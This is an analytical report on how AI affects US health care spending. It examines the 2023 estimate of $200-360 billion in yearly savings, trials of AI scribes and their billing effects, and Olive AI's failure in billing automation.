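| | Projected in 2018 for 2026 | Projected in 2026 for 2026 |
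|---|---|---|
| National health spending | $5.7 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| Share of GDP | 19.7% | 18.7% |

Americans are spending about $300 billion more on health care than the actuaries expected, but one percentage point less as a share of the economy, which is worth about $320 billion. Critics of Accenture's forecast could cite the first figure and defenders the second, and both are about twice the size of the forecast saving. The two comparisons give opposite results because the economy grew more in dollars than the actuaries had expected, partly through inflation.

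Neither number is a test of the forecast, just as the $800 billion rise in spending was not a test of RAND's. In their 2018 press release, the actuaries said they expected growth to depend mainly on incomes, medical prices and the ageing of the baby boomers. None of these depends much on AI. The projection also relied on past growth, so it may already have included some savings from technology, to the extent that such savings had slowed that growth.

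A saving of $150 billion is 2.5% of $6.0 trillion. Spread over nine years, it would lower annual spending growth by less than 0.3 percentage points. The errors made by CMS's actuaries are much larger than that, even over short periods. CMS's *National Health Expenditure Projections 2024-2033 Forecast Summary* estimated that spending had grown by 8.2% in 2024, a year that had already ended. The measured rise was a little over 7%, so the estimate was off by around $50 billion, a third of the saving Accenture forecast.

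Over longer periods the errors are enormous. Cutler and Klarnet (2026), in *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?*, compare actual spending in 2024 with a projection from 2010, adjusted for inflation. Spending was $977 billion lower than projected, a gap more than six times the size of Accenture's forecast. They attribute the difference to several causes:

- Slower growth in prices accounts for 24%.
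- Technology that saves money accounts for 21%.
- Lower demand, perhaps because of higher charges to patients and tighter insurance rules, accounts for 10% to 26%.
- Better health accounts for 7%.
- Prices that fall as products age, such as when drugs lose their patents, account for 6%.

These add up to between 68% and 84% of the gap, which leaves at least 16%, or about $156 billion, unexplained. The analysis would look about the same whether AI had saved the full amount Accenture forecast or nothing.

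Spending growth picked up in 2023 and 2024, just as AI was spreading through healthcare, but that timing is no better evidence against AI savings than the gap since 2010 is evidence for them. Spending rose by another 7.3% in 2025, according to *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* from CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower federal deficits. The official actuaries attribute much of the recent growth to greater use of care and higher spending on prescription drugs, and AI's part in the greater use of care is unknown.

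Cutler and Klarnet's estimate for technology is 21 percent of $977 billion, or about $205 billion a year, which shows that savings on Accenture's scale are possible. Their examples of such savings are medicines that prevent emergencies, and operations that have become cheaper and cause fewer complications.

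## The 2023 estimate of $200 billion to $360 billion a year

Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* that AI could save 5 to 10% of American health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. They wrote that the country could achieve this within five years, using existing technology, without making care worse or harder to get. Three of the four authors were consultants at McKinsey. The fourth was the Harvard economist David Cutler, who later co-wrote the comparison of actual and projected spending described above.

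Their estimate is much more careful than Accenture's. The researchers give a range, subtract the cost of running the AI, and explain each step clearly. But the percentages that matter most come from their own judgement.

### Who would save the money

| Group | Costs in 2019, billions of dollars | Net saving, billions of dollars a year | Saving as a share of the group's costs | Share of the saving that is administrative |
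|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private payers | 1,135 | 80–110 | 7–10% | about 20% |
| Hospitals | 1,096 | 60–120 | 5–11% | about 40% |
| Physician groups | 711 | 20–60 | 3–8% | about 50% |
| Public payers | 511 | 30–40 | 5–7% | about 20% |
| Other sites, such as dentists and home care | 817 | 10–30 | 1–4% | about 50% |
| Total | | 200–360 | 5–10% of national spending | about 35% |

Hospitals would save mainly by scheduling operating rooms and staff better and by preventing complications. Physician groups would have fewer missed appointments and manage referrals better. Insurers would process claims automatically, catch more fraud and help members stay out of hospital.

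Sahni and colleagues estimated savings for private payers, hospitals and physician groups by looking at each use of AI separately. For public payers, they scaled down the private payers' figure, assuming costs 45% as large and a savings rate three-quarters as high. For other sites of care, they scaled the physician groups' figure, assuming costs 115% as large and a savings rate half as high. These two scaled estimates add $40 billion to $70 billion to the total.

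A larger problem is that the total mixes costs with spending. Hospitals, physician groups and other sites account for roughly half of it, $90 billion to $210 billion. That part is a reduction in their cost of delivering care, not in what payers spend, but Sahni and colleagues describe the whole amount as a saving in healthcare spending.

Sahni and colleagues may also have counted some savings twice. Most of an insurer's costs are payments to hospitals and doctors, which helps explain why the five groups' costs add up to about $4.3 trillion when the country spent about $3.8 trillion on healthcare in 2019. The estimate includes prevented readmissions in the savings for both hospitals and insurers. If a readmission costs a hospital $8,000 to treat and the insurer pays $10,000 for it, preventing it lowers national spending by $10,000, but adding the two savings together gives $18,000. They excluded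 uses of AI that only win customers from a competitor, but they describe no adjustment for savings counted for both insurers and the providers they pay.

### The worked example for hospitals

Sahni and colleagues show one calculation from start to finish, for "quality and safety" in hospitals. This category includes software that warns staff when a patient is getting worse or is likely to be readmitted.

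American hospitals had revenue of $1,192 billion in 2019. Subtracting $96 billion in earnings before interest and taxes leaves costs of $1,096 billion. The researchers divide that into $250 billion of administrative costs, $508 billion of medical labour and $338 billion of other medical costs, such as supplies. Quality and safety tools mostly affect medical labour, and the researchers estimate that AI would save 2 to 4% of medical labour costs after subtracting its running costs. They report this saving as $15 billion to $25 billion a year.

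The multiplication gives a lower answer:

$$\$508 \text{ billion} \times 0.02 \approx \$10 \text{ billion}, \qquad \$508 \text{ billion} \times 0.04 \approx \$20 \text{ billion}.$$

A saving of $15 billion to $25 billion would need a rate of about 3 to 5%. The printed percentages may be wrong, or the researchers may have included some savings outside medical labour, since they write only that the tools "largely" affect it. An extra $5 billion hardly matters in a total of $200 billion or more. But it adds 25 to 50% to this item, and the estimate has 20 other items like it, for which the researchers publish neither the percentages nor the dollar amounts. (There is another small mismatch in the hospital figures. The text puts the hospitals' saving at 4 to 10% of their costs and the summary table at 5 to 11%. The table agrees with the dollar amounts.)

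Even if the arithmetic were right, hospitals would have to lower their payrolls to save the money. The estimated $15 billion to $25 billion equals the pay of roughly 210,000 to 360,000 nurses at $70,000 a year each.

### Data and experience

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Revenue of each group | National health expenditure data |
| Earnings, subtracted from revenue to get costs | McKinsey's proprietary data |
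| Division of costs into administrative, labour and other | The researchers' estimate |
| Share of costs that each use of AI saves | The researchers' experience |
| Annual cost of running the AI | The researchers' experience |
| Costs of public payers and other sites | Ratios from earlier research |
| Rates of saving for public payers and other sites | Assumption |
| Adoption | Assumed to reach full scale |

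There are good data on how much hospitals and insurers spend, but the share that AI would save is estimated from experience. Halving the assumed savings percentages would give a total of $100 billion to $180 billion, and the published evidence couldn't show which estimate was right.

Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments had measured AI's effect on costs, and they warn that some of their evidence is "less analytically rigorous than traditional economics papers." Experienced consultants may well know things that nobody has published. But they tend to see organisations that wanted to change and could pay for help, and those organisations probably save more than the average hospital would.

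The case studies that illustrate this experience all describe unnamed organisations. One hospital was losing operations to its competitors. Surgeons had reserved all of its operating-room time but used only about 60% of it. An algorithm that reassigned their slots increased the open time in the schedule by 30%. Urgent patients got treated sooner, but the change added capacity rather than lowering payers' bills. At another hospital, a virtual agent cut calls to the call centre by nearly 30%, and managers moved the staff to other work.

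The insurers' cases are closer to savings in spending. One insurer used AI to pick out providers whose bills looked suspicious, which helped lower its medical costs by about half a percent. If every private insurer achieved the same reduction, they would save about $5 billion a year, a small part of the $80 billion to $110 billion in the estimate. Another insurer predicted which vulnerable members were likely to return to hospital and had care managers contact them. Readmissions in this group fell by about 55%. Sahni and colleagues mention no control group, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean, as in the Camden trial.

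### One-time costs and full adoption

The estimate leaves out one-time costs, such as hiring specialists, adding computing power and cleaning up data. Sahni and colleagues put these at 1.0 to 1.5 times a year's savings, or $200 billion to $540 billion. That range still excludes replacing old core systems and some of the work of getting staff to use the new tools.

If the savings grow evenly and reach $200 billion in the fifth year, they will total $600 billion over the five years. One-time costs of $200 billion to $300 billion would leave $300 billion to $400 billion, or an average of $60 billion to $80 billion a year. That would still be an excellent investment, but it is well under half of the estimate's low end of $200 billion a year.

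Full adoption within five years is an even more generous assumption. Sahni and colleagues estimated that fewer than 10% of healthcare organisations had fully integrated AI into their work at the time. RAND had allowed fifteen years for electronic records to reach 90% of providers. The low estimate of $200 billion also assumes full adoption, so it is not a pessimistic case. If 40% of the industry adopted the tools, the same method would give $80 billion to $144 billion a year.

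Two comments appeared alongside the published version. In *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*, Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), who build and install AI tools at Duke University's health system, call the expected benefits "highly optimistic" in size and timing. They dispute the figure for one-time costs and point out that electronic records were expensive to install and did little for hospitals' finances. They had earlier put the cost of installing one model at one institution at nearly $220,000. Part of that cost arises because each hospital customises its records system and the data need cleaning every time.

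They add that repeating this at every American hospital would cost nearly $40 million. At $220,000 each, that would pay for only about 180 hospitals. Covering the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals would cost about $1.3 billion per model.

Even the corrected figure doesn't show that Sahni and colleagues allowed too little for installation. Their one-time costs for hospitals come to $10 million to $30 million per hospital, enough for roughly 45 to 135 models at Duke's price. It is more doubtful that those models would save the average hospital $10 million to $20 million a year.

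### Whether payment or management is the obstacle

In the other comment, Chan (2024), a physician and health economist at Stanford, says healthcare differs from other industries because most providers are paid fee-for-service and many face little competition, so they have seldom raised their profits by cutting costs. Hospitals and insurers will adopt AI for their own benefit. If lower costs don't benefit them, Chan argues, costs may not fall "even with highly effective technologies."

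Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that many economists blame the payment system, but say they aren't trying to settle that debate and focus on management. In their experience, an organisation needs a clear plan, skilled people, faster decisions, modern technology, well-organised data and a structure that gets staff to use the results. They argue that a hospital without these would struggle with AI even if it had every financial reason to save money.

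Chan finds these obstacles "somewhat generic" and sees little reason why a shortage of talent, for instance, should hold back hospitals more than other businesses. This is a little unfair, because Sahni and colleagues give some reasons specific to healthcare: hospitals are tied to one place and can't easily set up a technology office in another city, much of their data is in free-text notes, and clinicians worry that changing how they work could harm patients.

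Chan's objection is the more serious one for the estimate. Management problems can delay the savings, but a hospital that solves them all could still use AI to bill more, which would increase spending by patients and insurers. Sahni and colleagues report that, in their experience, organisations using AI had twice the five-year revenue growth of those that didn't, and they present this as a benefit of AI. Sendak and colleagues doubt the claim, and fast-growing organisations may just have more money to spend on AI.

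Sendak and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own projects. They write that under fee-for-service, the only hospital AI that consistently makes money is AI that improves operations, for example by moving patients through the emergency department faster. Tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, can reduce a hospital's income by preventing complications it would have been paid to treat. Quality and safety tools like these account for $15 billion to $25 billion in the worked example. They can pay for themselves when the provider shares in the savings.

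The two explanations predict different patterns of adoption. If management were the main obstacle, hospitals would have trouble with most kinds of AI, whether or not they brought in money. If payment were the main obstacle, tools that raise revenue would spread quickly and tools that only save payers money would spread slowly. *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report which found that the uses best suited to fee-for-service had spread fastest. McKinsey's *The health system CEO imperative* (June 2026) similarly says that AI has made a difference to health systems only in a few uses, such as coding, AI scribes and appeals against insurers' refusals to pay. Coding and appeals both bring in revenue.

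This evidence favours Chan, though not decisively. Coding and appeals are also repetitive office work that doesn't put patients at risk, so hospitals would probably have automated them early under any payment system. A better test would compare similar hospitals under fee-for-service and capitation to see whether those under capitation adopt more tools that prevent admissions.

### How the estimate lost its conditions

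The abstract mentions the five-year period and the use of existing technology. The one-time costs, the assumption of full adoption and the reliance on experience appear only in the body of the paper, and people who quote the estimate tend to leave them out.

*AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025), a blog post from the Washington think tank AEI, presents the estimate as something a 2024 economic study "found". It says existing AI could cut costs by up to $360 billion a year without harming quality, giving only the top of the range. It also warns that misaligned incentives might get in the way of these savings.

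Others made the estimate seem more recent than it was. In April 2026, when the estimate was more than three years old, Axios described a projection made "just two years ago" that AI could lower spending by 5 to 10% within five years, and added that things didn't seem to be heading in that direction. An article by Bonner Cohen of the Heartland Institute, another think tank, was on a news site's page of top stories dated January 2026. It calls the estimate "new" and repeats the phrase "within the next five years," so someone reading it there would expect the savings by 2031.

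McKinsey's later *Future of US healthcare* puts the "available improvement opportunity" at 9 to 15% of national health spending. That figure combines AI with other automation, cheaper places to deliver care, advances in medical science and new ways of organising care, so it is not an update of McKinsey's 5–10% estimate for AI.

### The 2026 paper and the end of the five years

In August 2026 Sahni and Cutler, with three new co-authors, published *The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending* (Sahni, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2026) in *NEJM Catalyst*, a journal about how to deliver care. Newer estimates need careful comparison with the 2023 one because health spending has grown. The original 5 to 10% of the $6.0 trillion that Americans are projected to spend on health care in 2026 would be $300 billion to $600 billion a year, even if AI is no better at saving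 money than it was in 2023. The technology has also changed, and the 2023 estimate explicitly left out generative AI, which writes text and now drafts clinical notes.

In the same journal, Kocher, Zhao and Duffy argue instead that AI is more likely to raise total costs in the short to medium term, because fee-for-service payment still dominates and a few large hospital systems and insurers control many markets. They still expect patients to benefit from better access and quality, but they think AI won't slow the growth of costs unless payment and market structure change significantly. Their argument is close to Chan's and concerns total spending, whereas about half of the 2023 estimate concerns providers' own costs. AI could therefore lower hospitals' costs by as much as Sahni and colleagues estimated, and total spending could still rise as Kocher and colleagues expect.

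The five years end in January 2028, counting from the first working paper in January 2023. *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending*, the book chapter version (Sahni, Stein and colleagues, 2024), kept the same wording, and counting from its publication would move the date to March 2029. The earlier date is fairer because the estimate relied on technology already available when the working paper came out.

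The early signs for the estimate are poor, though it's too soon to call it wrong. Patel and Singhal (2026), in *What to expect in US healthcare in 2027 and beyond*, another McKinsey publication, report that productivity in healthcare delivery fell by about 1% a year from 2019 to 2025, while it grew by 2% a year in the wider private economy. The healthcare figure measures labour productivity in private hospitals, where Sahni and colleagues expected some of the largest savings. The pandemic disrupted hospitals for part of this period, and productivity might have fallen further without AI.

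Many organisations also don't know what they have saved. In a McKinsey survey from late 2025, half of healthcare leaders said their organisations had put generative AI to use, and only 45% of those had calculated the return on their investment. If the savings haven't appeared by 2028, defenders of the estimate can say that adoption never reached full scale, which will probably be true. A better test would compare hospitals and insurers that fully adopted the tools with similar ones that didn't, measuring both their own costs and what payers spent on the patients' care.

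## AI scribes: time saved and money saved

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In 2017 Accenture expected such transcription tools to save 17% of doctors' working time. By 2026 researchers had compared thousands of clinicians with and without scribes and found a saving closer to 3% of a day in clinic.

### How scribes work and what vendors promised

The doctor asks for the patient's consent and starts an app, often on a phone. Speech recognition turns the conversation into text. A language model then picks out the medical content and arranges it under the usual headings, such as symptoms, findings and treatment plan. The doctor corrects the draft and files it in the EHR.

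*AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* (Robeznieks) describes an early rollout of an AI scribe at Kaiser Permanente's medical group in Northern California. Kristine Lee, one of the doctors in charge, said the software left small talk about children and pets out of the notes. It also made mistakes. When one doctor talked about scheduling a prostate exam, the note recorded the exam as done.

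Some of the promised savings were very large. Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors, published an interview, *Brendan Keeler, interoperability lead at HTD Health*, that puts the saving at three hours a day on data entry. It also describes software at $100 to $200 a month replacing transcriptionists who cost $40,000 a year. But Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, found that clinicians who later adopted scribes had been spending about 2.7 hours on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, so even eliminating all of that work would save less than three hours.

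Kaiser initially claimed that AI scribes saved most users an hour a day. Lee said the aim was to reduce burnout and to keep and recruit doctors, rather than to fit in more appointments.

In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), the Peterson Health Technology Institute expected AI scribes to become one of the most quickly adopted technologies in healthcare history. About 60 companies were selling them by then, according to Axios' *Early evidence shows AI scribes reduce burnout, but without financial improvement* (2025). The sales pitch was also changing. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky's *Policy brief* (2025) cites the vendor Ambience, which said in its funding announcement that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance," meaning that it helps with billing.

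### The UCLA and Wisconsin trials

Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles randomised 238 physicians into three groups in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). One group used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another used Nabla, and the control group wrote notes as usual. The trial ran for two months and covered about 72,000 visits. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group. DAX users spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be chance.

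UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so only about 23 seconds of the fall is due to Nabla. A study without a control group would have reported nearly twice that effect.

The physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits. If the whole gain came from those visits, the software saved about 78 seconds on each one. Using it for every visit might save less time per visit, though, because the physicians probably chose the visits where they expected it to help.

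The second trial, reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), took place at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. Researchers randomly assigned 66 clinicians to receive a scribe called Abridge in one of three waves, six weeks apart. Clinicians still waiting served as the comparison group.

Abridge saved 0.36 hours a day on notes, or about 22 minutes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Work outside normal hours fell by half an hour a day, but that result depended on a few extreme observations. Without the top 3%, the fall was 0.19 hours and no longer statistically significant. (Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* gives the saving in documentation time as 30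 minutes a day, which matches the fragile after-hours figure better than the one for notes.)

Differences in usage probably explain part of the gap between the two trials. The Wisconsin trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe and saw at least 20 patients a week, and its median usage was 71%.

### More care or more coding?

A much larger study by Rotenstein and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in April 2026, followed 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe and 6,772 who didn't, at five American academic health systems. It compared how each group changed over time. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall. Some of the time saved on notes apparently went to other EHR work, such as answering messages. Time in the EHR outside working hours did not change significantly.

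Scribe users also gained about half a visit a week relative to non-users. In the raw figures, their visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8 a week, but non-users' visits fell further. Using Medicare's 2025 prices, the researchers estimated extra revenue of $167 a month per clinician. Half a visit a week is about two a month, so the extra visits could explain the whole amount if each brought in around $80. The researchers say the revenue may also have come from better notes that supported higher billing codes.

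This wasn't a randomised trial, and at four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. Doctors who were planning to see more patients may have been more likely to sign up.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at billing at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), one of the five systems in the *JAMA* study. It compared 698 physicians who adopted scribes with 867 who didn't, across 1.2 million visits. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates, and had 0.80 more visits a week.

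UCSF reported that RVUs rose 5.8% and visits rose 2.8%. So extra visits account for roughly half of the additional billing, and the rest comes from billing more per visit.

Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether the second half reflects more services, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more than the visit justifies). All three are plausible. Busy doctors often fail to record things they did, so a scribe that records a second diagnosis may be correcting the bill. Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims, which is mildly reassuring, but an insurer can't tell from a claim alone whether a visit was more complex. To settle the question, reviewers would have to compare recordings of the visits with the bills, without knowing which doctors had used a scribe.

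Accurate coding is fairer to the doctor than upcoding, but the difference matters less to the payer because both raise the bill for a visit that would have happened anyway.

### Two hours a year or 20 minutes a day

Kaiser's figures show how far apart published savings can be. Feldheim (2025), in *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine*, reports that scribes saved Kaiser's doctors in Northern California 15,791 hours over 63 weeks. (The article converts this to 1,794 eight-hour days. The correct number is 1,974, so somebody probably swapped two digits.)

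According to Kaiser Permanente, 7,260 physicians used the AI scribe in 2,576,627 visits over more than a year. The time saved averaged about two hours per physician, or 22 seconds per visit.

In a 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, Estiri cites the same Kaiser research as showing that scribes save about 20 minutes a day. At that rate, Kaiser's 7,260 users would have saved all 15,791 hours in less than seven working days. It's unclear where the 20 minutes came from. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports a saving of that size, but for a group of 12 dermatologists.

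Usage explains much of the Kaiser puzzle. On average, users turned on the scribe for fewer than six visits a week, and the top third of users accounted for 89% of its use, according to Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction*. Those heavy users saved two and a half times as much time per note as the others. Combined with the total, these figures imply that heavy users saved roughly six hours each over the 63 weeks, which is more than the overall average of two hours but far less than an hour a day.

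In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern at the University of Chicago. Clinicians who used the scribe in more than 80% of their appointments cut their median time in notes by 3.7 minutes per appointment. Those who used it in 42–80% saved about half a minute, and those who used it in less than 18% saved nothing. Heavy users had longer notes to begin with, so they had more time to save.

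The results are easier to compare for the same hypothetical day, with eight hours of clinic and 16 visits:

| Source | Published saving | Use of the scribe | Minutes saved in the 16-visit day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | 22 seconds per visit | Counts only visits with the scribe | 6 |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla | 23 seconds per note | 30% of visits | 6 |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16 minutes per 8 patient hours | 32% of users had it on for at least half their visits | 16 |
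| Afshar and Baumann | 22 minutes per day | Median of 71% | 22 |
| Pearlman and colleagues | 1.8 minutes per appointment | 48% of visits | 29 |

The range is now 6 to 29 minutes, which is still wide but more plausible. The upper figure is too high, because Chicago's clinicians averaged only about 105 appointments a month, or about five a day. At that rate, they would save nine minutes a day.

Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, wrongly reports the *JAMA* study's 16 minutes as a saving per visit. Over 16 visits, that would be more than four hours, which is impossible because the doctors spent only 2.7 hours on documentation in total.

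A typical clinician who uses a scribe in only some visits probably saves about 10 to 20 minutes per full day of clinic. Heavy users can expect to save more. In the *JAMA* study, those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes.

### Burnout

The evidence that scribes make doctors' work more bearable is stronger than the evidence that they save money. In the Wisconsin trial, scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Professional fulfilment barely improved. In the UCLA trial, burnout scores improved by about 7% with both products, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this.

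DAX users felt better too, even though DAX saved them no measurable time. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the *JAMA* study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout that other studies have found. Doctors may value looking at the patient instead of the screen, or not having to remember every detail until the evening. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians described less mental strain and more attention to patients.

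Some of the improvement may also come from expectations, since doctors always know whether they have a scribe, and the Wisconsin clinicians had all volunteered to try one. But the drop of 21 percentage points in high exhaustion would be worth having even if it were half as large in a stricter study.

None of this lowers healthcare spending by itself. Doctors who are less exhausted could save their employer money by staying in their jobs, but these studies did not measure resignations. The closest evidence is from the Wisconsin interviews, where nearly all of the ten clinicians said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software, but such statements are a weak guide to how many people quit.

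### One clinician's yearly balance

Sacra estimates that Abridge costs about $2,500 per clinician per year, while Nabla costs $119 a month and DAX $600 a month. At the *JAMA* study's saving of 13.4 minutes in the EHR per clinic day, a physician who spends three eight-hour days a week in clinic, 46 weeks a year, would save about 31 hours a year. A vendor could value that time at $4,600, using a rate of $150 an hour, but the employer pays the same salary as before.

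The extra revenue of $167 a month comes to about $2,000 a year. That would cover Nabla, at $1,428 a year, but not DAX, at $7,200, and it falls slightly short of the price of Abridge. UCSF's $3,044 would cover Abridge with about $500 left over. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare, so actual revenue could be higher, but extra visits also require some staff time and supplies, and installing the software costs money.

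Turnover could matter more than any of this. If replacing a physician costs $500,000 in recruitment and lost income, an invented but plausible figure, then scribes that prevented one departure a year among every 200 physicians would save $2,500 per physician a year. That would be enough to pay for Abridge without any other savings. A study would need thousands of physicians to detect an effect that small, so the lack of evidence is not surprising.

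The table assumes half that effect, one departure avoided per 400 physicians:

| Per physician per year | Provider | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | −$2,500 | $0 |
| Revenue from extra visits and codes | +$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| 31 hours of physician time | $0 in cash | $0 |
| Turnover avoided | +$1,250 | $0 |
| Balance | +$750 | −$2,000 |

The provider makes a small net gain, and the payer spends $2,000 more. That money may pay for about two dozen extra visits, which may well be worth $2,000 to people who have been waiting for an appointment, or it may pay for the same care billed at higher codes. Either way, with 500,000 clinicians, payers would spend an extra $1 billion a year, less than 0.02% of national health spending. Coding could change more than it did in these early studies, especially where payment depends on patients' recorded diagnoses, as the next section describes.

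GAO's short review *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (July 2026) calls the overall effect on spending uncertain. It warns that if scribes record more diagnoses and services, insurers, employers, patients and taxpayers could bear the cost. The only study it cites on time savings found a reduction of 20%, or two minutes per appointment, which is at the favourable end of the evidence.

Under capitation, the provider earns nothing from an extra visit. Without the $2,000, the physician in the table would cost the provider $1,250 a year, so the scribe would have to pay for itself through retention or lower staffing. That fits Kaiser's emphasis on keeping its doctors. The time savings alone would not have justified the purchase on financial grounds. At $150 an hour, Kaiser's 15,791 hours are worth about $2.4 million, while 7,260 licences at $2,500 would cost $18 million a year. (Kaiser presumably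 negotiated a lower price, but it would need a discount of nearly 90%.)

The two main ways of making a scribe pay, extra visits and better retention, also conflict. A commentary on the *JAMA* study, quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, warns that health systems could waste the benefit by filling the saved time with more visits. Our physician gets back about 40 minutes a week, and an extra half-visit a week, at 30 minutes per visit, uses 15 of them. If an employer demanded two extra visits a week, they would take 60 minutes, more than the scribe had saved, and the employer might also lose the improvement in retention.

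The clearest cash saving comes from replacing human scribes. UW Health had been paying for remote human scribes for 250 clinicians. Afshar and Baumann report that only 35 clinicians still used them after the AI rollout and that costs had fallen by $4.4 million, about $20,000 for each clinician who gave up a human scribe. By then 556 clinicians had AI scribes. At $2,500 each, their licences would cost $1.4 million, leaving a net saving of at least $3 million.

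Most clinics can't save money this way because they don't have human scribes to replace. Human scribes may also have saved doctors more time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme at two emergency departments where human scribes cut documentation time by 36%. Still, $20,000 a year is a lot to pay for any extra time saved, and UW Health has cut its budget by $2 million because of the savings.

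## AI in billing and insurance approval

Billing and insurance paperwork look like the easiest place to save money with AI, because a hospital can cut this paperwork without changing anyone's treatment. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts American spending on healthcare administration at more than $1 trillion a year. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites an estimate that about $350 billion a year is waste, including fraud.

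### Olive AI

Olive, founded in Columbus, Ohio, in 2012, sold hospitals software for repetitive office work such as checking patients' insurance and requesting prior authorization. In 2018 its founder, Sean Lane, said the technology could shift $1 trillion in costs "to things that matter," according to Columbus Business First's *Why did health tech unicorn Olive AI shut down* (2023). That is about as much as the United States spends on healthcare administration and nearly three times the estimated waste.

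Olive also advertised that its software would lower customers' administrative spending fivefold, according to eMarketer's *Olive's failures shouldn't challenge the promise of AI*. Taken literally, this claim means that a hospital spending $50 million a year on administration would instead spend $10 million.

By 2022 investors valued Olive at $4 billion. That April a reporter interviewed 16 people, including current and former employees, for Axios' *4 billion health tech startup Olive overpromises and underdelivers* (2022). She found that Olive based its savings figures on rough estimates and often delivered only a fraction of what it promised. It tracked a customer's savings only if the customer asked. One former employee said in Axios' *Local health tech startup Olive overpromises* (2022) that some hospitals "won't touch" Olive because they knew people who had "been burned."

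Sixteen interviews can't establish the average shortfall, and unhappy employees are probably more willing to talk to reporters. But if Olive didn't track most customers' savings, it couldn't have known the average either.

Olive laid off 450 people in July 2022. Lane blamed fast growth and a lack of focus, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Once high-flying unicorn Olive AI sells two key businesses, winds down operations*. The company closed on October 31, 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The rise and fall of Olive AI*. Its failure is weak evidence about billing software in general. Its staff had grown sevenfold in two years, which would strain any company, and language models that can read a whole patient record were only beginning to reach hospitals when it closed.

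### How a fuller note becomes a larger payment

Later products promise hospitals more revenue as well as less paperwork. American doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels, up to level 5. Suppose a patient comes in about a sore knee and mentions that her blood pressure pills make her dizzy:

1. The doctor examines the knee and lowers the dose of the pills. In a hurry, the doctor would have written a note only about the knee. An AI scribe records both problems and the change of prescription.
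2. Coding software, or a human coder, compares the note with the billing rules. Since 2021 the level has depended mainly on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took.
3. The fuller note supports level 4 instead of level 3.
4. The insurer pays, say, $130 instead of $90 for the same visit.

Insurers usually pay hospitals a fixed sum for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG). Many groups have higher-paying tiers for patients with complications, and one secondary diagnosis can be enough to move a patient into a higher tier. Coding software can scan a patient's laboratory results, detect a low red blood cell count and suggest a diagnosis of anaemia. If the hospital adds that diagnosis to the bill, the payment may rise even though the patient got no extra treatment.

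Insurers can gain from fuller notes too. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run Medicare plans and the government pays them a fixed sum per member, adjusted for the member's recorded diagnoses. Dai and colleagues point out that the doctor or hospital benefits from extra diagnoses only if its contract with the insurer gives it a share of the money. They cite a Virginia health system that recorded 14% more such diagnoses per visit with a scribe, and a Texas cancer practice where documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit.

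Patients may also pay more. Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, warns in the NIHCM Foundation's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher* that an AI scribe could turn a preventive visit into a visit about a medical problem, and that the patient might not find out until the bill arrives.

### Office visits after scribes arrived

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the data company Trilliant Health, analyzes insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the system. For new patients, the share rose by 13.5 to 19.5 points, reaching 80% at one system.

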